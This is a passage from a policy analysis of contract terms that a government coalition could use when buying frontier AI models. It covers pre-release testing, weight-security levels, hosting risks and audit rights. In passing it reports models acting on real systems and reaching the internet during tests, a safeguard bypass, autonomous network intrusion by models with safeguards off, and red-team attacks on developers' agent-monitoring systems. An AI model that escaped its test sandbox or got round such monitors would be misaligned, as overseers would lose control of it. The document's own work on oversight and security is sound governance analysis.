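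But a contract would not stop a determined administration, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill will treat a warning from a senior official almost like an order. In June, before the voluntary framework was ready, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, against releasing GPT-5.6 without government approval, according to sources cited by Tom's Hardware.

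The coalition can still make a refusal less damaging and slightly more expensive. The contract could provide that:

- Only a binding written order fully excuses the developer. If it withholds a model because of an informal request, the coalition pays a reduced price until testers get access.
- The developer tells the coalition within two working days that it has withheld access, and on whose instructions, unless the law forbids this.
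- The coalition can keep using the previous model at the old price and does not have to adopt one that its testers have not seen.
- When the obstacle disappears, testers get their full period with the model, even if it is already on sale.

The price reduction should be modest. A large penalty would leave the developer caught between two governments, and it would choose its own.

The coalition should also agree with Washington on the order of testing. If US agencies take 30 days and coalition testers then take the 20 business days in the EU code, testing lasts 58 calendar days. If both test at the same time, it lasts only 30. The American official said the concern was to protect US systems first, so a compromise might let foreign testers start in the third week, after US agencies have had time to find the most urgent flaws. Testing would then last about six weeks.

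The US government could also accept AISI as one of the "trusted partners" that receive covered models early. It has not published criteria for choosing these partners (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). It is therefore hard to predict whether a foreign institute could qualify, though no published rule excludes one.

### Four ways to organise the testing

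A coalition could send each model to every member of the Network, to one lead institute, or to an accredited private tester. It could also skip testing and ask only for other testers' results. The table assumes that a full test takes two weeks.

| Design | Time needed | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Network member tests | 20 weeks in sequence, 2 weeks in parallel | Each government can rely on its own findings | Ten places from which the model or the results could leak |
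| One lead institute tests for all | 2 weeks | One experienced team can protect the model and work closely with the developer | The US can cut off the whole coalition by blocking one institute |
| An accredited private tester | 2 weeks, plus time to appoint it | It can employ Americans, who may keep access when foreigners lose it | Somebody has to accredit it and pay it without creating a conflict of interest |
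| Members receive only results | No extra time | It costs almost nothing | Members can't check the results or ask new questions |

The institutes have very unequal resources, which is a problem for testing by every member, even though that option looks fairest. Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government body of its kind. A small institute might have no staff free to test a frontier model with reduced safeguards and nowhere secure enough to do so. The developer would also have to support ten teams. If each team cost it $500,000 per release (an invented figure), three major releases a year would cost $15 million, compared with $1.5 million for a single institute.

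More testers also mean more chances of a leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that even the American programme could attract attackers, because it collects sensitive details about models in federal systems. Developers can reduce the risk with accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything testers do, and limits on what each person can see. Tests also need to be isolated, because a model has already acted on real systems during an AISI test.

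A private tester could avoid some of the political trouble. Tillipman, the procurement scholar, argues that the US should publish common standards and let accredited outside assessors test models against them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres funded by the US government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they do not depend on developers' money. But the centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so a foreign coalition probably could not hire them.

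The coalition could instead accredit its own tester in the United States and pay it from a common fund. An American tester with American staff might have kept its access in September. The US government could still stop the tester from passing detailed findings abroad, so this works better as a backup than as the main plan. Accreditation should probably also cover how a firm isolates its tests, because tests run by the private firm Irregular accidentally let models reach the internet.

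Developers would find it easiest to accept a term that gives governments only the test results. This suits members that would never test models themselves, but somebody the coalition trusts has to do the testing. If every government waited for somebody else's report, they would all depend on the developers and on CAISI, which has stopped publishing its assessments.

The most practical arrangement is for AISI to lead the testing and share the results with every member, with a private tester in reserve. Other members could send staff to work at AISI, where they would learn its methods and have less reason to suspect the British of withholding findings. They could also contribute tests that AISI lacks, such as those in Japanese or Korean. The members would have to pay AISI for this work, because British taxpayers have no obvious reason to fund testing for other countries.

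### Twenty weeks of tests and seven weeks of releases

As a hypothetical example, a developer might release four models every seven weeks. If ten institutes tested each model one after another, for two weeks apiece, the last would finish after 20 weeks. By then the developer would have released about 11 more models.

Even a single institute could fall behind. Suppose three developers each release four models in seven weeks, and a full test occupies one team for two weeks. Testing all 12 models would take one team 24 weeks, so the institute would need at least four teams to keep up. If each test took the 20 business days in the EU code, it would need seven.

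The coalition should therefore reserve full tests for the most important models. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the depth of access to the size of the change. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability would justify grey-box or even white-box access. If only three of the 12 models needed a four-week test, two teams could handle them. The institute could check the other nine with automated tests that take a day or two.

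Someone has to decide which releases are major. In June, Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer in a hurry could use such wording to call almost any model a minor update. A better rule would give testers a short look at every new model and require a full test if scores on an agreed set of dangerous tasks rise by more than a set amount.

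A faster method is to start testing before the model is finished. Developers save intermediate versions during training, and testers can use these to prepare their tools and find problems early. But these versions may be quite different from the final product. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even within 20 business days.

A coalition will notice if a developer sells a model that the coalition's testers never saw, but changes made after testing are harder to detect. To catch such changes, testers could keep their special access for a month after release and repeat a sample of their tests on the final version. If a model completed 40% of the cyber tasks before release and 60% afterwards, the developer would need to explain the increase.

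### What happens after a bad result

Testers can mistake a minor weakness for a serious one. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the US government imposed export controls three days later. Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws. According to Anthropic, several less capable models, including competitors' models already on sale, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers very little they couldn't already get from other models.

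Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. The US lifted the controls on 30 June. A quick comparison with existing models might have saved some of those 18 days, so the coalition's testers should do this comparison before they raise an alarm.

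The industry has no agreed scale for how serious such a weakness is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a weakness by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The coalition could start from these criteria, but its testers should help set the thresholds, because the scale would apply to the products of the companies writing it.

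When testers find a serious problem, they should tell the developer at once and give it, say, five working days to reply or offer a fix. They would then test the fix and send all members a short summary. Each government would decide whether to use the model, wait, or limit it to routine office work. If Germany waits and Canada does not, the developer loses only the German sales. The contract should not make Germany pay a minimum charge for a model it has declined for safety reasons.

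Testers should not decide whether a government uses a model. They can report that the model completed a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, but a minister has to weigh that result against the benefits of using it. Developers may also be more willing to share embarrassing information with a technical team that has no power over their sales.

### A right to test and a right to delay

A right to test lets the coalition's institute use a model before release and report what it finds. The coalition should not ask for a right to delay, which would let it stop the developer from releasing the model to anybody until the tests are over. As the earlier example of a 30-day wait showed, a delay would cost the developer far more than the contract brings in.

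Developers have reason to fear that testing will delay releases. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US government while officials checked its cyber abilities. Altman hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI said publicly it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default". The president's order had described participation as voluntary only weeks earlier.

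Tillipman explains how purchasing can also turn a voluntary programme into a requirement. An agency might first give bidders extra credit for taking part in testing and later refuse to buy from those that do not. FedRAMP, the US security programme for cloud services, began as official guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to federal agencies and was eventually written into law. Developers' lawyers know this history and will want the coalition's clause to state that it gives governments no power to approve a release.

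The coalition can safely agree to let a developer release its model to other customers on the planned date, even if the tests are unfinished, and should write this into the clause. To stop developers from handing over a model the night before release, the clause should also bar the developer from selling the model to the coalition until testers have had their full period.

This gives the developer a reason to provide early access without threatening a penalty. In the earlier example, the coalition's 30-day wait cost Anthropic $16 million in lost sales per release, or about $550,000 a day. If the company gave testers the model 20 days before public release, the coalition would wait only ten days after it, and the loss would fall to about $5.5 million. If it gave them the full 30 days, it would lose nothing. Private customers would get the model on the same date in every case, so the term would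 give the developer little reason to prefer them.

A right to test does not protect the coalition from other people's use of a dangerous model. If AISI found that a new model could break into hospital networks, the members could refuse to buy it, but criminals elsewhere might still get access on release day. Testers could ask the developer to wait, and the developer might well agree after reading the evidence. If it did not, the members could warn their hospitals and ask the US government to intervene. The EU could also consider using its powers under the AI Act to restrict the model in Europe. Two weeks' warning would make all of these steps easier.

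## Security standards for model weights

Testing a model before its release does little good if someone later steals its weights. A customer who wants a model's help with a crime has to get past filters on the developer's servers, and the developer can close the customer's account. A thief with the weights faces neither obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the altered version widely.

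Governments that use a model over the internet never hold its weights, but a theft could still harm them. The thief might use the model to attack their hospitals or power grids. An intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to change them, for example to make the model give officials bad advice about one country. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled thief could leave the original file untouched, so the theft might go unnoticed. A lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

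A stolen model is also cheap to run. The American research institute RAND estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), while training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Terms on weight security have to apply across the whole company, because developers use the same weights to serve every customer. But developers also want to prevent theft, so they should readily accept a clause that requires the security they already have. Stronger requirements are harder to negotiate.

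### The five security levels

The usual scale for weight protection comes from the same RAND report. RAND defines each level by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Secure logins, prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted storage, monitoring, access only for staff who need it |
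| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million | Few copies, few people with access, hardened interfaces |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 experts, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing, strict limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The same agencies' top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, shielded buildings, intensive staff vetting |

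A hardened interface lets a researcher query the model or run an approved experiment without being able to copy the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running by keeping them encrypted until they reach a protected part of the chip, so someone who controls the rest of the computer can't read them.

Limits on outgoing data work because model weights are much larger than the answers a server sends. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and a server produces 10,000 tokens a second (both figures are invented). At about four bytes per token, the server needs to send only 40 kilobytes a second. A thief who used all of that allowance would need 579 days to get the weights out. With 100 such servers, it would take less than six days, so the developer also has to limit and monitor the total sent by all servers.

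*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) builds on RAND's levels with a draft standard for the top one, written with advice from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single facility, on a network with no outside connections. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, which means starting now because secure buildings and chips take years to develop. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

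A coalition should not demand SL5 for the models it buys. The draft SL5 standard is mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research. A developer that kept a model's weights only on a network without outside connections could not serve the model to the coalition over the internet.

Even perfect weight protection would leave other ways to copy a model's abilities. One is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese developer Zhipu of copying American models' cyber abilities this way, and reports that new defences have cut the data lost to distillers by roughly 90 to 99%. Research know-how is even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five separate levels for it and notes that some of it can leak through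 a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A contract should start with the weights, because a developer can keep them in a few places and count the people who have access.

### Attackers who use AI

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network, the institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that an amateur with an ordinary account could steal from an AI developer.

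AI makes RAND's table harder to use, because the table describes attackers by how many experts they have, how long they work and how much they spend. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run cost an estimated $50, which is within the budget of the amateurs at SL1, although a network like the one in that run would presumably have stopped them before. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources. A criminal gang that obtained a comparable model without safeguards might manage an operation that used to require a spy agency.

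The levels still work as descriptions of an attack's quality, whether people or AI models carry it out. But a 2025 assessment that a developer was safe against ten human experts is little evidence that it is safe against ten experts with a model like GPT-6.2 Astra. A contract that uses the levels should therefore require a new assessment every year, and another whenever the developer builds a model that is much better at hacking. The assessor could use that model, without its safeguards, to attack an isolated copy of the developer's network. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so the required level need not rise every time attackers improve.

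### What developers already promise

The EU's code of practice contains the most specific duties. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups without state backing. The code lists measures such as encryption, a register of every device and place that holds the weights, and independent security reviews, though developers may substitute others that work equally well. An earlier draft required at least RAND's SL3, but the final text of July 2025 names no RAND level. The code also exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

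California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their methods for protecting unreleased weights and to follow them. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer with modest security can comply by describing its methods accurately.

Developers' own safety frameworks go further in some respects but are hard to compare. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended SL2 for most dangerous abilities, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic introduced stronger protection that year with Claude Opus 4. The protection was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop the most sophisticated state hackers or insiders.

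In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt development of any model with "Critical" abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. It has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as Critical for cyber abilities. Unless OpenAI has changed this rule, it must have specified those safeguards and controls, and the coalition should ask to see them.

Government standards have developed more slowly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), a RAND study of how to enforce security rules, refers to future NIST standards with the words "when developed". NIST announced in August 2025 that it was preparing versions of its general security controls for AI systems. The UK published a voluntary code on AI cyber security in January 2025, but it sets a baseline for all kinds of AI systems and was not written to stop a spy agency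 from stealing a frontier model. The SL5 draft builds on NIST's general controls, as many company security programmes do, so a coalition that wants its own list should also start from those controls.

### The cost of a six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive gave some evidence of how long security improvements can delay a new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main reasons were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic separately paused some releases to improve its misuse filters, though *Anthropic announces six-week delay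 for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the two decisions as one.

The announcement also shows that Anthropic did not consider its existing security good enough for its next generation of models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month to guard against weight theft, and had warned there that safety measures might slow its progress and affect its revenue growth.

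The earlier example of a release delay, which assumed that a new model raises customers' spending by 20%, gives a rough idea of the cost. If the next model reaches customers 42 days late, Anthropic would lose about $1.55 billion in sales, based on its third-quarter revenue. That is more than ten times the lower estimate of the profit on a $1 billion contract. The true cost could be much smaller, because Anthropic might make up some of the time later in training and only part of the delay was for security.

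Anthropic has just delayed training, without being asked, to reach a security standard. No coalition could have paid for such a delay. A clause holding Anthropic to that standard would therefore demand little more of the company, and would stop it from quietly lowering the standard when a competitor catches up. A clause requiring a further six weeks of delay would probably fail.

A developer pays for better security once and every customer benefits, so the coalition would not be unusually expensive to serve. A developer could still reject the contract and keep selling to banks at its present security level. The coalition should therefore demand the same level from every bidder, so that accepting the term doesn't put a company at a disadvantage against other bidders.

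### Four ways to enforce a standard

Mitch and colleagues studied how seven American compliance programmes, in fields such as nuclear power and health care, get companies to follow security rules. They proposed four compliance models for AI. The table uses their ratings.

| Model | Who enforces it | Security achieved | Burden on industry | Could a coalition copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards | A regulator with inspectors and fines | High | High | Only by passing laws |
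| Authorisation for government use | The government's purchasing office | Medium | Medium | Yes, through the contract |
| Industry certification | A body run by developers | Medium-low | Low | It could accept the certificates |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | Only the help, such as sharing intelligence about threats |

Authorisation for government use suits a coalition best because it relies on buyers' power to choose suppliers. Mitch and colleagues describe a version in which a US government office decides how much security a model needs for its intended use. An accredited assessor tests the developer's security, the developer submits a plan, and the office decides whether agencies may buy the model. Afterwards, the developer must scan its systems for weaknesses, report incidents and be reassessed after a major update. If it leaves a serious problem unfixed,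 the office can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

A coalition should base the required security level on what the model can do, with a higher tier for any model that government testers or its own developer consider highly dangerous. Mitch and colleagues instead match the level to the sensitivity of the buyer's data: up to SL3 for personnel or financial records, SL4 for law enforcement or infrastructure data, and SL5 for secret intelligence. This makes sense if the main worry is tampering with a model that agencies rely on, but it works badly for theft. If a coalition used GPT-6 Astra only to draft letters, these tiers would require at most SL3, even though a stolen copy would be just as good at hacking.

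The authorisation also has to cover the developer's internal machines. American agencies already use frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues note that this lets a developer sell to the government without applying the full set of security controls to its internal development systems. Those systems also hold the weights, often before the model goes on sale. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. A certificate for the cloud service would not cover those devices.

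Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could deter developers from selling to the US government at all. A coalition can reduce this risk by offering a single assessment that all its members accept, so that a developer doesn't have to go through ten separate ones. If the US government created its own authorisation, the coalition could accept it for most purposes and add only the requirements it didn't cover.

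The US government has more reason to welcome security standards for model weights than to welcome foreign testing, since it also wants to keep American weights away from rival states. It might still object to foreigners inspecting an American laboratory.

### Three drafts of the clause

The shortest draft would name a level: "The developer shall protect the weights of every frontier model to at least SL3." Everyone in the field would recognise the aim, and the developer could choose how to meet it. But a buyer can't check a level directly, because it is a judgment about which attackers would probably fail. RAND describes the newer framework for research know-how as descriptive, not prescriptive. After a theft, the two sides would also have to argue about who the thief was, because a developer that promised SL3 would have failed if a criminal gang took the weights but might have kept its promise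 if a spy agency did. A court might be unable to decide, since the thief may never be identified.

The coalition could instead list the controls it wants. With invented numbers, a draft might require that:

- no more than 50 people can read the weights directly;
- two people approve every copy;
- staff use the model through hardened interfaces unless a senior security officer grants an exception;
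- the developer records every place that holds the weights and checks the record each month;
- an automatic limit on outgoing data would keep a thief from removing a full copy in less than 90 days.

An assessor can check each of these controls by reading the access list, trying to make an unauthorised copy, or measuring how much data can leave. After a theft, the coalition would only have to establish whether the controls were working. As in the notice clause, the theft itself should carry no penalty.

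A list of required controls goes out of date, though, and a company may comply with it without becoming much safer. Mitch and colleagues call this a "checklist mentality". For example, a developer could cut its access list to 50 people but not count an automated research agent with the same access. The coalition should let the developer replace a control with a better one if the assessor agrees, and should review the required controls each year.

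The third draft would require an annual certificate from an assessor with a security clearance, meaning government permission to see secret information. The buyer can check who issued the certificate, when, and which buildings and systems it covers, but not whether the assessor did a good job. An assessor that depends on developers for its income might be reluctant to fail them, so the coalition should choose the assessor, or at least approve a short list. The audit clause should cover how the assessor works.

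Developers have begun to allow outside scrutiny. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Mascellino reports that the September accord between the White House and six AI companies also covers internal controls and audits. But every evaluator with deep access is another possible insider threat. Assessors and government testers should therefore be able to inspect the controls without being able to copy the weights.

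The coalition should combine the drafts. SL3 could be the stated aim for most frontier models and SL4 for the most dangerous. The list would contain the duties, and the certificate would confirm that the developer had performed them. Developers will probably accept SL3, which is close to what some already say they do. They may agree only to a dated plan for SL4, because it is a defence against spy agencies and some of the technology is immature. If an assessment found a weakness, the developer could have 30 days to fix a critical one and 90 days for a moderate one, the periods Mitch and colleagues suggest. The coalition could stop buying new models from a developer that missed these deadlines.

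Not every member should receive the assessor's full report. An attacker could learn from a good report which door has a weak lock, which employees can approve a copy of the weights, and which alarm doesn't work. Software flaws may take days to fix, but the SL5 draft warns that developers can't quickly retrofit secure buildings or hardware, so a leaked report could be useful to a thief for years. A member's own intelligence service might also want a copy of the weights.

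The certificate should therefore show members whether the developer passed each group of controls, what the assessor examined, and how many fixes are overdue. A few cleared specialists could read the rest at the developer's offices without taking copies. If the assessor's clearance is American, US secrecy rules may prevent even that, so the coalition should agree on the certificate's contents with the US government before work starts.

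### The conflict with local hosting

Governments have good reasons to want a model on machines in their own country. Local hosting can keep their data away from the developer, and they may hope it would protect them if the United States cut off foreign users again. But each site that holds the weights gives thieves another target.

Suppose a well-protected site has a 1% chance of having the weights stolen in any year, a weaker one has a 3% chance, and thefts at different sites are independent. These assumptions are invented. The chance of at least one theft in a year from n equally secure sites is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the yearly chance at each site.

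| Where the weights are | Chance of theft in one year | Chance of theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| One well-protected site | 1% | 5% |
| Ten well-protected sites | 10% | 39% |
| One well-protected site and nine weaker ones | 25% | 76% |

To keep the total yearly risk at 1% across ten sites, each site's risk would have to be about 0.1%, a tenth of the single site's. Thiergart and colleagues require every facility on an SL5 network to meet all the requirements, because attackers can choose the weakest one. If each extra site cost $50 million a year to secure (also an invented figure), nine would cost $450 million a year. That is more than the higher estimate of the developer's profit on the $1 billion contract, so the coalition's members would have to pay for the extra security.

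The example probably exaggerates the difference. Sites often run the same software, so a single flaw might expose all of them or none, and adding more sites would then raise the risk by less. Developers that sell through large cloud companies may already keep weights in many data centres. If a model were already at 30 well-protected sites, nine more would raise the yearly risk from 26% to 32%. A developer that objects to hosting in Canberra should therefore be ready to say how many copies it keeps elsewhere.

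Even with confidential computing, which is meant to keep a machine's owner from reading the weights, a developer would have to trust a government that runs the building not to open the machines. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips don't claim to stop physical attacks. *AI Security Priorities* describes stronger hardware that might make hosting safe at sensitive government sites.

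Such hardware also would not protect a government buyer from an American cutoff. If the developer holds the keys that unlock the weights, it can turn the model off remotely, and the US government can order it to do so. If the buyer holds the keys, it can keep using the model but could also copy the weights, which the US government may not allow for the most capable models. During reviews before release, the US government keeps models in high-security environments and logs access in detail, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

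For most work, members would do better to share one or two well-protected sites, perhaps one in Europe and one in Asia. With two sites, the yearly risk in the example would be about 2%. Members with stricter rules could host an older or weaker model themselves for routine work and connect to a shared site when they need a better one. A thief gains little by stealing the weaker model if anyone can already download an equally capable one.

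## Audit rights and the checking of compliance

Without audit rights, a coalition would have to take the developer's word for most of what happens to government data and model weights. Some developers already allow outside evaluations, but they choose the evaluators and keep some control over what the evaluators publish. Developers are likely to resist a right to annual audits by a government-chosen auditor more than any of the other four terms.

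### From certificates to inspections

The weakest audit right lets the buyer read certificates and reports, such as SOC 2 reports, that the developer has already commissioned for other customers. The developer has decided what the auditor looks at. A right to ask written questions lets the buyer choose the subject, but the developer still writes the answers, though a false answer could give the buyer grounds to end the contract.

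If the buyer commissions an independent report, a specialist chooses which records to examine and tests whether the controls work. Interviews can reveal things nobody wrote down, such as a shortcut engineers take when a deadline is close. An on-site inspection is the most intrusive form of audit, because auditors work on the developer's own systems, read raw logs and try to get around the controls.

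| | Data use | Incident reporting | Testing promises | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing certificates | Whether access and deletion controls worked on the systems examined | Whether the company has a reporting procedure | Very little | Whether general controls worked, if the certificate covers the machines that hold weights |
| Written questions | Where the developer says the data goes | How many incidents the developer admits to | Which versions the developer says it gave testers, and when | How many people and places have access, by the developer's count |
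| Independent report | Whether a sample of training files contains the coalition's data | Whether a sample of internal alerts led to notices | Whether the model on sale matches the one tested | Whether each required control worked |
| Staff interviews | Exceptions that engineers made to the rules | Warnings that never reached managers | Pressure to rush a test or hold back a version | Workarounds, such as copies on laptops |
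| Inspection on site | Which routes lead from customer storage to training systems | Whether raw logs show events missing from the incident register | Whether the developer weakened the safeguards after the tests | Whether an auditor can make an unauthorised copy |

An auditor can compare two models by their digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. If the weights serving the coalition have the same fingerprint as the weights that testers used, they are the same model. The developer can share the fingerprint without revealing anything about the weights. The filters around the model need a separate check.

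Samples can miss rare violations. Suppose a developer's systems produced 10,000 internal alerts in a year, and the company failed to report 20 that it should have reported. An auditor who reads 200 alerts at random has about a one in three chance of finding at least one of the 20. Reading 1,500 would raise the chance to 96%. An AI model could sort all 10,000 and pick out the ones a person should read.

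Auditors usually learn more by attacking a control than by reading about it. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises from 2026. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI. The testers found new weaknesses at both companies.

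### How banks audit cloud providers

European banks have already dealt with a similar problem, because many depend on a few technology companies that no single bank could easily inspect. This dependence has grown quickly, with cloud services rising from around 4% of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17% in 2025, according to a supervisor's article published by the think tank Eurofi (2026).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms responsible for the risks their technology suppliers create. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the firm, its appointed auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, confirms that firms can send an outside auditor or join other customers in a pooled audit. In its 2019 outsourcing guidelines, the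 European Banking Authority had already allowed pooled audits and told banks not to rely only on certificates for critical work.

The customers run and pay for these audits. Members of the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, a non-profit association of financial firms, agree on the scope, the method and how to share the cost, according to a discussion hosted by BrightTALK. They can use their own auditors or appoint a firm. London banks used the accounting firm Grant Thornton for a pooled audit of a major cloud provider. Journal of Cyber Policy's *The WCIT and Grant Thornton collaborate on first global audit* reports that the City of London body behind the project began looking into pooled audits five years earlier, so a coalition should not expect to set one up in a few months.

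Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes through the association's audit every year. For the 2024 audit, the banks' auditors worked at two locations, in Europe and North America, and compared AWS's controls with a published list of cloud security measures. They covered data protection, incident response, access controls and the ability to keep running after a failure, according to *AWS successfully completes CCAG 2024 pooled audit with European financial institutions* (2025). The participating banks share the findings, but each remains legally responsible for judging its own risk. Coalition members could also share one report, with each government making its own decision.

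Cloud providers have mainly resisted open-ended inspections of data centres that many customers share, because a visitor might see or disrupt another customer's data. They prefer to provide certificates. DORA partly accommodates them by letting providers and customers agree on other forms of assurance where an audit would affect other customers' rights. Some banks have also been slow to renegotiate their contracts with providers, according to the Eurofi article, and supervisors are pressing them to finish.

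The banks' greatest advantage is that the law requires them to have these rights. A provider that refused would risk losing much of the European financial industry, whereas a coalition could withhold only its own order. EU supervisors can also oversee critical providers directly. Their first list of these providers, from November 2025, includes AWS and Google Cloud, according to ICTTF's *DORA*. Google therefore has experience of outside scrutiny, but an audit of its cloud service would not necessarily show how it trains its Gemini models or who can copy their weights.

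DORA also makes it less likely that audit rights would drive developers toward private customers. A European bank that used a frontier model for a critical function would probably have to ask the developer or cloud provider for similar rights. ABBL's *DORA* (2026) describes how Luxembourg banks have begun to audit a critical supplier jointly to avoid repeating the work. A retailer or a software company has no duty to ask for audit rights, so it would still be an easier customer than a government.

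### The EU's model clauses for buying AI

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, also let a public body audit whether the supplier is complying with them, and the supplier must cooperate. The clauses are voluntary. One version is for high-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and a lighter one is for other systems. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which has to cover matters such as payment and liability.

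A coalition could start from the clauses, since public lawyers in EU countries may already know them. But the clauses cover only a particular AI system and its supplier. If a Spanish software firm sold a ministry a benefits system that runs on a Claude model, the ministry could audit the firm, but its auditor would not gain access to Anthropic's research cluster, where an incident or a theft of weights might occur.

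The coalition would therefore need wider wording in the undertaking that the developer signs directly. The clause could read: "Once a year, and after any serious incident, the coalition's auditor may examine the records, staff and systems needed to check each promise in this contract, including promises about models that the coalition does not use." Developers would resist the last phrase most, but without it the coalition could not check the company-wide terms.

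### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that an outsider can learn a lot inside a frontier developer, though the public may get to read little of it. The research institute had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

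METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It called its access to internal data unprecedented, in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It received test scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and that Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

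METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

For someone drafting an audit clause, METR's comparison of two versions of the same document is more useful than the estimate. Brinsa recounts that the risk report Anthropic published in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of the company's research. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one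 leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling the figure "roughly two" rather than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have made the comparison.

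In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Anthropic had used the survey to support its view that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with that view on other evidence, but thought the company's report did not adequately support it. Auditors should therefore get the data behind a developer's claims as well as the summary.

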